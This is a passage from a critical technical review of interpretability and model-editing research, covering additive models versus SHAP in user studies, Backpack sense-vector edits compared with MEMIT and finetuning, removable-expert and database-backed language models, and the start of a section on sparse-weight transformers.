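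A developer cannot edit a model through SHAP. To remove the asthma effect from the boosted trees, she would have to change the data or features, retrain the model and check what it had learned.

The two displays also differ in how they show gaps in the data. In the real pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as zero, meaning that staff hadn't measured it or had assumed it was normal, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues discovered this because the heart rate curve had an odd shape. A SHAP plot has one dot per patient, so the gap would appear as empty space. Only the additive model's curve would show how the model would treat a new patient with a rate of 80.

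An additive model with enough features is too large for people to read in full. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for hospital readmissions, with 4,456 terms. They examined the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, rather than going through all the plots. A SHAP chart gives a similar view of a single prediction, but the additive model also lets the user see the full curve that each number comes from.

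### Six problems for data scientists to find

Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They built these problems into a task using data from the 1994 US census, in which a model predicts whether a person earned more than $50,000. They randomly assigned 11 other data scientists to one of two tools. Six used an additive model from the InterpretML package, and five used SHAP with a boosted-tree model. The two models had almost the same test accuracy, 0.907 and 0.904. Participants received a tutorial, explored the data and the model, and answered ten questions, six of them about the planted problems.

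| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed age to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Changes over time | Asked if the 1994 model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Split federal workers into three categories with similar names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
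| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly hours into four broad ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, although the counts in their table give 2.6. Both figures overstate how well participants debugged, because the two problems that most people recognised were questions of judgement with no hidden fault to find. On the four problems planted in the data, participants succeeded only 11 times out of 44, even though the questions named the affected feature and the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests.

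The counts combine the two tools, so this part of the study can't show which one worked better. Separate counts would probably not have settled it either, because there were so few participants. Even if all four who noticed the problem with age had used the additive model, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, would give *p* ≈ 0.06.

Participants over-trusted both tools. The altered ages produced a spike at 38, which one user of the additive model noticed but accepted: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user compared the plot with the data, found that they matched, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the fault was in the data, so this check could not reveal it. Some participants trusted the tools because they were publicly available and widely used. Two others, one with each tool, made little use of the tools because the explanations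 were less clear or informative than they had expected.

### The larger survey

Kaur and colleagues then ran a survey with the same data and models, and analysed responses from 197 people with machine-learning experience. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups of about 50, which saw either the additive model or SHAP, with either normal or manipulated plots. In the manipulated plots, they rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Participants saw the results of commands that people in the first study had used, but could not explore the data themselves.

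Users of the additive model answered more questions about the plots correctly than SHAP users did, were more confident that they understood the plots and reported less mental effort. When the plots had been manipulated, they also rated the model as less reasonable than SHAP users did. This is the study's best evidence that an additive model might help people catch errors.

But this scepticism didn't extend to the outcomes closest to debugging. Few people in any group wrote that they were suspicious of the data, the model or the tool, and the groups didn't differ significantly in this or in how ready they thought the model was for deployment. About two-thirds of participants rated its readiness above neutral.

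Participants could also read a plot correctly without fully understanding it. Only 1.9% could accurately explain what the score axis meant on the plots for a single feature, and only 5.6% could on the explanations of single predictions. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. Participants who read the plots more accurately tended to give lower deployment ratings, but this may reflect their experience, since people who had used machine learning for longer were better at reading the plots and less willing to deploy the model.

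Kaur and colleagues assigned participants at random and registered their analyses in advance, so their survey can be used to compare how easily people read the two tools' output. It can't separate the effect of the model from that of the plots, because they didn't also use SHAP on the additive model. They would have preferred to, but it required too much computation. The additive model's advantage could therefore come from clearer charts, which SHAP's developers could copy.

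The lack of a difference in suspicions is weaker evidence. If 5 of 50 SHAP users and 10 of 50 additive-model users had voiced a suspicion, the difference would not have been statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage of that size.

### Visible coefficients and missed mistakes

The additive model and SHAP both show the user more numbers, which can itself be a problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression model, the simplest kind of additive model, in which every curve is a straight line. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants also saw the model's coefficients, so any difference in behaviour between the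 groups came from the display.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Because the researchers had invented the apartment, it had no true price. They measured how far participants' own estimates differed from the model's price, and a larger difference meant that participants had done more to correct the mistake.

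| Experiment | People | What was new | Effect of seeing the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | First version | People corrected the mistake less (*p* = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Much lower prices, typical of the US | People corrected it less (*p* < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference (*p* = 0.85) |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning that the apartment was unusual | People corrected it less without the warning (*p* < 0.001); no significant difference with it (*p* > 0.99) |

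The differences in experiments 1, 2 and 4 were modest, roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations when converted from the test statistics. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In experiment 4, a short warning removed the disadvantage, which supports this explanation. The warning also helped people who saw only the predictions, so checking for unusual cases could help with any type of model.

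These results don't show that SHAP would have been better, because the groups without coefficients received no explanation at all. With an average of 1.5 bathrooms, SHAP would have shown people that the bathrooms added 1.5 × $350,000 = $525,000 to the price. Such a large amount might have alerted them to the mistake, or it might have been one more number to distract them.

The experiments also tested lay people judging one apartment at a time. The researchers themselves had designed the apartment using the coefficients, which showed that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say this analysis would have been harder with a black-box model. A developer with time to study the coefficients may therefore benefit from them, even if they distract someone making a quick decision.

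Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) did include SHAP in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. Each person used one interpretable model, either a linear regression or a decision tree, and one random forest, a black-box model that combines many trees. Only some saw SHAP values for the random forest. Participants had to predict the model's output for a student or a house and then name the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

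Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between interpretable and black-box models on either task. In education, people predicted the output best for the random forest without SHAP, while in property they did best with SHAP. Linear regression and SHAP worked best for identifying the most important feature. People who saw a decision tree often chose the feature at the top of the tree, even when another mattered more.

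The second task favoured SHAP. Participants saw a single student or house but had to name the most important feature for the whole model, which confused some of them. Participants shown SHAP values could answer correctly even if they misunderstood the question, because the largest value nearly always belonged to the most important feature overall.

Neither task measures whether people catch errors. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw the coefficients of a two-feature model best anticipated its predictions, but people who saw coefficients were worse at correcting the model's large mistake. Bell and colleagues also didn't test a model with curves for each feature, so their results provide little evidence about the additive models in the pneumonia study.

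### Letting doctors redraw the curves

An additive model's clearest advantage over SHAP is that experts can edit it directly. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for doing this. One panel shows the model's updated performance after each edit, another describes the people whose predictions have changed, and a third keeps a history so users can undo edits and record their reasons.

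In the main example, doctors replace part of the pneumonia model's age curve with a gradual rise in risk between the ages of 81 and 87. If the score is 0.15 at 81 and 0.39 at 87, a straight line between them rises by 0.04 a year and gives an 85-year-old a score of 0.31. If the original curve gave 0.20 at that age, the edit raises the patient's predicted odds of dying by about 12% (a factor of *e*^0.11).

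This describes what doctors can do with the tool, but to show that they corrected an error, we would need evidence that the new curve is better. Caruana and colleagues had noticed a jump in risk around age 86 and suggested that it could be an artefact of the model, or that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. Smoothing the curve is sensible if the jump is an artefact. If doctors do treat these patients differently, smoothing removes a real effect that an insurer might want to keep in the model.

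Users also have to decide which curves to inspect. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a later paper on GAM Changer, explains that the tool opens with the most important feature, measured by its average absolute contribution to the score. A dangerous effect can rank low by this measure if it applies to few people. If only 1% of patients had asthma, a score of −0.9 for those patients would give the feature an average contribution of about 0.02. Rankings based on average SHAP values have the same weakness.

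The performance panel can't show whether an edit to the asthma curve is right either. The test patients came from hospitals that gave people with asthma intensive care, so the original curve predicts their deaths well. Correcting it could lower measured accuracy even if it made admission decisions safer. To measure the benefit directly, researchers would need to know what happens to such patients without intensive care, and withholding that care would usually be unethical.

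### A test with a reference model

Experimenters can avoid this problem by making a model worse on purpose and comparing it with a better one, as Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) did in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* They trained an additive model on a small sample of the data to predict hourly bicycle rentals. It learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. They then trained another model on the full data and treated the ranges where the two differed most as the first model's errors.

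The 42 participants saw the flawed model's curves. They practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the true number of rentals after each one. They then predicted rentals for new cases without this feedback, with an average error of 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. They also answered eight questions about where the model went wrong, each with six options, and got about 33% right, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

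The curves may not explain this result. Participants could have learned about the errors from the feedback, or already known that fewer people cycle in strong winds. Everyone saw the curves. The two groups differed only in that one could consult a chatbot and the other a page of written answers, and their results did not differ significantly on any of the three measures.

Controlled studies comparing how well additive models and SHAP help people catch errors are hard to find, even among work from 2025 and 2026. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger experiment that varies whether people see the curves and adds a black-box model, but they don't mention SHAP in their plan.

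## Are language models built for editing easier to correct than ordinary transformers?

Doctors can redraw one curve of an additive model without changing the others. The Backpack language model allows similar edits. Its predictions are sums of fixed parts, so a developer can change one part and know which way it will push every prediction that uses it. In the main test of this idea, editing those parts worked better than finetuning the same model by standard methods. It didn't clearly work better than the best methods for editing an ordinary transformer. Those methods gained more on facts but less on grammar and stereotypes.

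### Sense vectors and why their edits are predictable

When Hewitt and colleagues introduced the Backpack in 2023, they gave each of the 50,257 words and word fragments in its vocabulary 16 sense vectors. These aren't dictionary senses. One vector for "science" raises the scores of "fiction" and "fictional", and another raises those of "replication" and "citation". To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far:

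*o* = Σⱼ Σₛ αⱼₛ *c*ⱼₛ

Here *c*ⱼₛ is sense *s* of the *j*th word, and αⱼₛ is a non-negative weight. An ordinary transformer computes these weights from the whole text. The score of a candidate next word is the dot product of *o* with that word's vector, *e*, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Each sense therefore contributes αⱼₛ(*e* · *c*ⱼₛ) to the score. The part in brackets is the same in every sentence, so only the weight αⱼₛ changes between sentences. Editing a sense vector doesn't change these weights, because the transformer that computes them doesn't use the sense vectors.

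Suppose one sense of "nurse" adds 2.0 to the score of "she" and −0.5 to the score of "he" before weighting. In a sentence where its weight is 0.4, it raises the score of "she" relative to "he" by 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0, which multiplies the odds of "she" over "he" by *e*, or about 2.7. Where its weight is 0.1, it multiplies the odds by about 1.3. Deleting the sense removes both effects, so the developer knows in advance that the odds of "she" will fall wherever the model uses this sense. She doesn't know by how much, because the weights come from a transformer she can't read.

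Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many job titles in the Backpack carried a gender stereotype, so they set it to zero. They measured bias by dividing the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the smaller, then averaging over sentences such as "My CEO said that". An unbiased model would score 1. Setting sense 10 to zero reduced the Backpack's score from 4.34 to 2.88, and tuning how much of it to remove for each job reduced the score to 2.16. For a dense transformer, they removed the direction that separates "he" from "she" from each job title's input vector, which reduced its score only from 7.02 to 6.72.

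However, the editing method used on the dense model was weak. The model's later layers could rebuild the stereotype from the rest of the input vector, and a method that changed those layers might have done much better. The Backpack also started with less bias, which Hewitt and colleagues could not explain.

They also edited a fact by replacing "Apple" with "HP" in the sense vectors of "MacBook". When given a sentence about the MacBook, the edited model then wrote about HP. They present this as a demonstration and give only sample texts, which don't show how often such an edit works.

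### How MEMIT edits an ordinary transformer

MEMIT, a locate-and-edit method, is the most thoroughly tested way to edit ordinary dense transformers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a way to change thousands of facts at once. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses it to represent locate-and-edit methods.

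Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. MEMIT treats the last weight matrix of a feed-forward part as a lookup table. The input, or key, represents a subject such as "Michael Jordan", and the output, or value, represents what the model knows about him. To make the model say that Jordan plays baseball, MEMIT takes four steps:

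1. Find the layers to edit with causal tracing. The researchers add noise to the subject's input vectors until the model no longer gives the right answer. They then restore the original activations at one place at a time and see how far the answer's probability recovers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, this led them to a run of six layers.
2. Find a target. At the last word fragment of the subject, in the last of those layers, search for a new activation that makes the model predict "baseball". The search uses several random opening phrases, so that the edit doesn't depend on one context.
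3. Divide the work. The first of the six layers has to supply a sixth of the difference between the old activation and the target, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on.
4. Rewrite the weights one layer at a time, measuring the activations again after each change because it affects all the later layers.

The change to each weight matrix is

Δ = *R K*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where *K*₁ contains the keys of the new facts and *R* the difference between the values they should produce and those they produce now. *C*₀ records how strongly existing keys use each direction of the input, which the researchers estimate from a sample of ordinary text. The formula balances storing the new facts against preserving the old ones.

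Suppose a layer has two input neurons and existing subjects mostly use the first, so that *C*₀ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The new fact's subject activates both neurons equally, so its key is (1, 1). The formula gives Δ = *R* × (0.05, 0.47). Nearly all the change goes to the second neuron, where it disturbs less of what the layer already stores. The edited subject receives the sum of the two unrounded values, about 0.53 of the requested change. But another subject that activates only the second neuron receives 0.47 of the change, although nobody wanted to edit it.

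This kind of spillover appeared in the real tests. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 false facts into GPT-J and counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the true one. The edits succeeded on 98.9% of the original prompts and 88.6% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, where the answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable 83.5% of the time before editing and 73.7% after. The model's text remained fluent, whereas ordinary finetuning made it badly repetitive. On a separate set of 10,000 true facts, the edited model gave the right answer 96.7% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed.

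MEMIT edits a fact in only one direction. To teach a model that Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple, a developer has to edit "Tim Cook is the CEO of" and "The CEO of Apple is" separately. Backpack edits probably have a similar limit, because changing the sense vectors of "Nauru" can help the model name Nauru's capital but doesn't change the sense vectors of the capital's name.

### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

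MEMIT's success seems to show that causal tracing finds where a model stores its facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this by tracing 652 facts that GPT-J knew, editing each at several layers, and checking whether edits worked better at the layers where tracing had found more of the fact.

They mainly used ROME, MEMIT's predecessor, which edits a single layer. They measured success by how much an edit raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. Many facts appeared to lie outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but editing the usual layers still worked. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding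 the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

In Hase and colleagues' tests, ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, which is one reason for caution. When nearly every edit works, tracing has little variation to predict, and much of the 94.7% may reflect failures at the last layer. But they found the same pattern when they judged edits by paraphrases and by the effect on similar subjects. They also tried other editing methods, including MEMIT, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

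The relationship was strongest for an edit designed to resemble causal tracing by training the model to give the right answer to a noisy input. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results for each fact to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, so an edit at one can override information at another. Causal tracing may still correctly show where a fact is during normal use. It also helped identify the kind of place to edit, since edits work better at the last word fragment of the subject than elsewhere. But a successful edit doesn't prove that a developer found the original source of an error. Hase and colleagues tested short factual prompts on models of up to six billion parameters, so their findings may not apply to other behaviours or to much larger models.

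A Backpack avoids part of this problem. The developer can see exactly how much a sense vector contributes to a prediction, and removing the vector removes that contribution. She still has to choose which of the roughly 800,000 vectors to change, and in the first experiments people picked them by hand.

### Learning from one simple example

In *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) automated this choice and compared the result with other ways of correcting a model. They gave each method one simple example of every behaviour they wanted to change, then tested it on harder text. The table shows the six tasks.

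| Task | Training example | Test | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | "The capital of Romania is", followed by the answer | A paragraph about Romania that leads up to its capital | At least 20% probability for the capital |
| Company heads | A sentence naming Renault's CEO | A paragraph that leads up to the name | At least 5% for the name |
| Stereotypes | A group and a stereotyped trait to avoid | A natural sentence that invites the trait | Less than 0.1% for the trait |
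| Gender bias | "The nurse said", followed by "she" or "he" | A more complex sentence | Probabilities within a factor of 1.5 |
| Recent topics | A paragraph about a newly prominent person or thing | The opening of its Wikipedia article | At least 5% for names in the article |
| Hard syntax | A rare verb after a simple subject | The same verb in a more complex sentence | Correct form at least 16 times as probable as the wrong one |

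A method could score well on these tests while damaging the model's other behaviour, so Hewitt and colleagues limited how much an edit could raise the model's loss on general text. They used limits of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% of the original loss. The Backpack's loss was about 3.0, so the middle limit allowed a rise of about 0.0003.

### Choosing which senses to finetune

Their method, sense finetuning, scores every sense vector by how much the model uses it for the training example compared with ordinary text:

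importance = (total weight when predicting the answer) − λ × (average total weight in ordinary text)

For tasks with two possible answers, such as "he" and "she", the first term covers both. In most experiments, λ was 1,000, which strongly penalises senses that the model uses everywhere.

Suppose a sense of "Nauru" has a weight of 0.30 when the model predicts the country's capital, Yaren, and an average total weight of 0.0001 in ordinary text. Its importance is 0.30 − (1,000 × 0.0001) = 0.20. A sense of "the" might have a higher weight for the same prediction, 0.40, but an average total weight of 0.002 in ordinary text, so its importance would be 0.40 − (1,000 × 0.002) = −1.6. The method would choose the sense of "Nauru", and changing it should have little effect on sentences that don't mention the country.

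For each example, the method selects about ten senses, finetunes them together and freezes the rest of the model. To make an answer more likely, training moves each selected sense's vector towards the answer's vector and away from the average vector of the words the model currently predicts. Senses with more weight in the example move further. In the real experiment, the method selected senses of the fragment "aur" from "Nauru", and training raised those senses' scores for "Y" and "aren", the two fragments of "Yaren".

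### Results on the Backpack

Hewitt and colleagues compared sense finetuning with two standard methods, full finetuning and LoRA, on the same 170-million-parameter Backpack. Full finetuning updates all the weights, while LoRA freezes them and trains a small correction to some of them. All three methods penalized changes to predictions on ordinary text, and the researchers tried 25 settings for each method on each task. The table shows the success rate before editing and each method's gain in percentage points with the 0.0001 cap.

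| Task | Before | Full finetuning | LoRA | Sense finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 9.9% | 2.3 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Company heads | 3.1% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Stereotypes | 76.3% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| Gender bias | 9.2% | −0.6 | −0.1 | 11.7 |
| Recent topics | 23.0% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Hard syntax | 56.4% | 2.4 | 1.1 | 15.1 |
| Average | 29.6% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

Sense finetuning was clearly better on gender bias, syntax and stereotypes. Gender bias and syntax accounted for about three-quarters of its average gain. The differences on company heads and recent topics were about the size of the variation between runs. The advantage on capitals was larger, but the edited model still succeeded on only about 14% of the test paragraphs, far fewer than larger models do without editing.

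Much of sense finetuning's advantage came from teaching the model the verbs with less damage to the rest of the model. With the loosest cap on the increase in general loss, full finetuning improved syntax by 16.7 points and sense finetuning by 16.4. When the cap was ten times stricter, full finetuning's gain fell to 2.4 points, while sense finetuning's was still 15.1.

### Edits that spread too far

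An edit can damage a model's predictions on sentences that resemble the training example even when its general loss stays low. Hewitt and colleagues therefore wrote tests in which the edit should not apply. After training on the capital of Japan, for example, a model should still predict "Kyoto" in a sentence about that city's temples. They measured the loss on the correct text before and after editing, so a positive change in the table's last column means the model got worse.

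| Cap | Method | Average gain in success (points) | Average change in loss where the edit should not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Full finetuning | 5.7 | −0.1 |
| 0.001 | LoRA | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.001 | Sense finetuning | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.0001 | Full finetuning | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 0.0001 | LoRA | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.0001 | Sense finetuning | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.00001 | Full finetuning | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.00001 | LoRA | 0.1 | −0.1 |
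| 0.00001 | Sense finetuning | 4.8 | 0.0 |

With the loosest cap, sense finetuning did serious damage on two tasks. Training the Backpack to avoid stereotypes about certain groups raised its loss on dictionary definitions of those groups by 7.2, making a typical definition about 1,300 times less probable. With the middle cap, the loss on these definitions rose by only 0.5. But the loss on ordinary sentences containing the subjects and verbs from the syntax task still rose by 1.9, making a typical sentence about seven times less probable.

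Linearity helps explain this, because an edited sense makes the same words more or less likely wherever the model uses it, including in sentences where the developer would not want that. This was not a problem in some tasks. For example, after the gender edits, the model could still use the right pronoun for a nurse whom the text had already called "she", probably because it could copy the earlier pronoun.

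Sense finetuning therefore had its best results under the strictest cap, where it kept an average gain of 4.8 points, compared with 0.3 for full finetuning. Its edits also showed almost no sign of spreading too far.

### How MEMIT compares when it knows the subject

These results compare three ways of editing the same Backpack model. They show that its sense vectors are a good place to edit it, but not that a Backpack is easier to correct than an ordinary transformer.

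Hewitt and colleagues tested MEMIT only on Pythia, a family of ordinary transformers with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. MEMIT did worse than LoRA on average, but the test put it at an unusual disadvantage. MEMIT edits the activation at the end of a sentence's subject, so it has to be given the subject. To give every method the same information, the researchers gave MEMIT the whole opening phrase, such as "The capital of Romania is", as the subject. MEMIT therefore made its edit at "is" instead of "Romania".

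They then reran MEMIT with the exact subject marked. The table compares both versions of MEMIT on the largest Pythia model with sense finetuning on the Backpack. The cap is still 0.0001, and gains are still in percentage points.

| Task | MEMIT, whole phrase | MEMIT, exact subject | Sense finetuning on the Backpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 2.7 | 21.0 | 4.3 |
| Company heads | 1.7 | 21.8 | 0.6 |
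| Stereotypes | −0.1 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Gender bias | 7.3 | 32.2 | 11.7 |
| Recent topics | −0.1 | – | 0.6 |
| Hard syntax | 1.2 | −0.2 | 15.1 |

When given the exact subject, MEMIT gained far more on capitals, company heads and gender bias. The gain on gender bias surprised Hewitt and colleagues because MEMIT was designed for editing facts. It gained almost nothing on stereotypes and syntax. This is less surprising, since Meng and colleagues had said that MEMIT doesn't cover linguistic knowledge.

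Hewitt and colleagues call the exact-subject version an "oracle" and argue that developers will often have only an example of the text they want. This objection is reasonable for a long paragraph about a recent topic. But a person can quickly mark the subject in "The capital of Romania is", and someone correcting a list of facts would probably have the subjects already, so the exact-subject results are more relevant to that job.

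The comparison has other problems. Pythia-6.9B has about 40 times as many parameters as the Backpack and was trained on different text, so it may have got more of the capitals right before editing or needed a smaller change to pass the 20% threshold. The Backpack started at 76.3% on stereotypes, so it could not have gained more than 23.7 points. The researchers tried only ten settings for each method on Pythia but 25 on the Backpack, and found that results depended heavily on the choice of settings.

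They chose MEMIT's layers by causal tracing and didn't test others, citing Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing doesn't reliably predict editing success. But that finding is also a reason to search for better layers, as *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) did, so MEMIT might have done even better with other layers.

A fairer test could use an existing dense model. For their 2023 paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters on the same text as the Backpack, and the two models had nearly identical general loss. Editing this transformer with LoRA and MEMIT on the six tasks, with the subject marked where possible, would remove most of the differences in size and training.

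### Lending the Backpack's edits to GPT-J

Developers who want the Backpack's edits without its limited abilities can apply them to a larger model. Hewitt and colleagues ran GPT-J alongside two copies of the Backpack, one before and one after sense finetuning, and added the difference between the two to GPT-J's predictions:

log *p*(new) = log *p*(GPT-J) + β[log *p*(edited Backpack) − log *p*(original Backpack)] + a constant

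The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β controls the strength of the correction. Suppose GPT-J gives "Yaren" a probability of 5% and sense finetuning has doubled the Backpack's probability for it. With β = 1 and no other changes, GPT-J's 5% doubles to 10%, which becomes about 9.5% after rescaling. GPT-J's own parameters stay the same. Running both Backpacks takes little more computation than running one, because they share the transformer that computes the weights.

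The table shows average gains over the six tasks in percentage points, compared with finetuning GPT-J directly.

| Cap | Full finetuning of GPT-J | LoRA on GPT-J | GPT-J with the Backpack's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| 0.0001 | 2.3 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

Borrowing the Backpack's edits beat both kinds of direct finetuning only under the strictest cap. Hewitt and colleagues regard the stricter caps as arguably the most important, because an edit should change as little else as possible. But under the middle cap, LoRA did no visible damage on their tests of whether edits spread too far, while the Backpack's edits raised the average loss on those tests by 0.53. A developer would have little reason to insist on the strictest cap if the middle one gave better edits and no detectable harm.

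The averages again don't show how results differed between facts and grammar. With the middle cap, LoRA raised success on company heads by 16.6 points, while the Backpack's edits raised it by only 1.0. On syntax, LoRA gained 6.2 points and the Backpack's edits gained 18.1. Under a stricter cap, LoRA's gain on company heads fell to zero, though with ten settings tried per method, luck in the search could explain part of that drop.

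The experiment also omits MEMIT, even though Meng and colleagues had already shown that it could make thousands of edits to GPT-J. The experiment's results support Hewitt and colleagues' suggestion that developers could design one model for ability and another for editing, but only for the kinds of behaviour the Backpack handles well. The case for adding a Backpack to edit facts remains weak until someone compares it with MEMIT on the same model.

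### Switching off experts

Other designs aim to remove knowledge by switching off part of the model. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) built *Monet*, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word to a few small subnetworks, called experts, instead of using the whole layer. They gave each layer 262,144 experts so that each expert could specialise in a narrow topic, such as chemical compounds. To save memory, they formed these experts by pairing each of 512 first halves with each of 512 second halves.

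Each expert has a half in common with 1,022 others, so deleting its weights would damage those too. To remove one expert without affecting the others, a developer has to block its combination of halves and leave the weights in place.

Park and colleagues, who developed Monet, say that users can remove subjects, programming languages or toxic content from the model without reducing its general performance. Before any removal, the better version of Monet with 4.1 billion parameters averaged 51.1% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for a dense model of similar size that they trained in the same way. The architecture therefore reduced performance only slightly at this scale.

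They also compared Monet with a post hoc alternative. When they replaced activations in Gemma 2 2B, a dense model from Google, with reconstructions from sparse autoencoders, its average benchmark score fell from 57.1% to 47.3% or 33.7%, depending on which activations they replaced. They argue that such losses make autoencoders unreliable for controlling a model. The losses show that the reconstructions are poor, but they don't measure the side effects of an edit that keeps the original activation and adds only the change caused by editing one feature. With that kind of edit, the model behaves exactly as before wherever the feature is inactive.

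*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) compares this kind of design with a better set of alternatives. Its method, REX, moves hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity into experts that developers can remove. The paper tests REX against nine ways of training a model to forget, in six settings. All of them use the same harmful text to forget and the same general text to retain, so a difference in data can't be mistaken for an advantage of removable experts. However, each of the nine methods ran with only one random seed, so small differences between them and REX could be due to chance.

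Steerling-8B is larger than Monet and has a concept module that gives developers an obvious place to make edits. But we can't tell from the scores that Madsen and colleagues report whether changing one of Steerling-8B's concepts works better than using LoRA or MEMIT on a dense model of the same size.

### Keeping facts in a database

Limited-memory language models keep facts in an external database instead of in their weights. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), a small language model first marks the facts in the training text and adds database lookups for them. The main model then learns to make the lookups but isn't trained to predict the facts they return, so training does little to make it memorise them. Its developers say that correcting or deleting a fact then takes only a simple change to the database. *Co-LMLM* (2026), a later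 version of the design, contrasts this with changing facts stored in weights, which usually takes more training and often weakens the model's general abilities.

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested whether deleting a fact from the database makes the model forget it. They asked the model questions with the full database, with the relevant fact and its aliases deleted, and with the fact deleted and the database switched off. If the model still answers correctly with the database off, the fact must be in its weights. If, after the deletion, it answers correctly only with the database on, it must be using other entries.

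Over 12,228 deletions, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time with the database switched off. With the database on, it did so 0.7% of the time using the developers' own database and 13.6% of the time using one that Raeesi and Roed had filled with misleading near-duplicates. For example, after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, an entry about its "seat of government" could still lead the model to answer "Washington, D.C."

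These percentages understate how much the model retained, because it often answered incorrectly even before any facts were deleted. With the near-duplicate database, its accuracy fell from about 33% to 13.6%, which is equivalent to keeping about two-fifths of its original correct answers. With the developers' database, its accuracy fell from about 46% to 0.7%, equivalent to keeping less than 2% of them.

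The 0.11% figure is good evidence that the weights don't readily supply deleted facts, but weaker evidence that the facts are gone, since a model trained to look things up may answer badly without its database even if its weights contain traces of the answer. Raeesi and Roed compare their result with published findings that ordinary models memorise training text, but they didn't use MEMIT or another method to delete the same facts from a dense model. They also tested deletion but not correction, which requires the model to give a new answer as well.

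A database is still an attractive design for facts that change often, such as the names of company heads, because a developer can inspect each entry and undo a mistake. It helps less with other faults. Changing an entry wouldn't correct gender bias or verb agreement errors, because the model learns those patterns in its weights.

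## Do sparse-weight transformers make bugs easier to find or fix?

A developer who wants to find out why a model gets a learned pattern wrong, such as matching brackets in code, has to read the model's weights. Sparse-weight transformers should make this easier because each neuron has only a few connections to trace. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI read part of one and found a fault that dense models share. But they didn't try to fix it, and they didn't test whether someone studying a dense model would have found it just as easily.

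### Training a sparse model and pruning it to a circuit

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training.

Such a model still has too many connections for anyone to read, so they pruned it for one task at a time. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Pruning has three steps:

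1. Attach an on–off switch to every node. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to the activations that pass between layers.
2. Train the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. Each switched-off node stays fixed at its average activation over the training data.
3. Take the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss, usually 0.15 (roughly an 86% probability for the right answer), and count its edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

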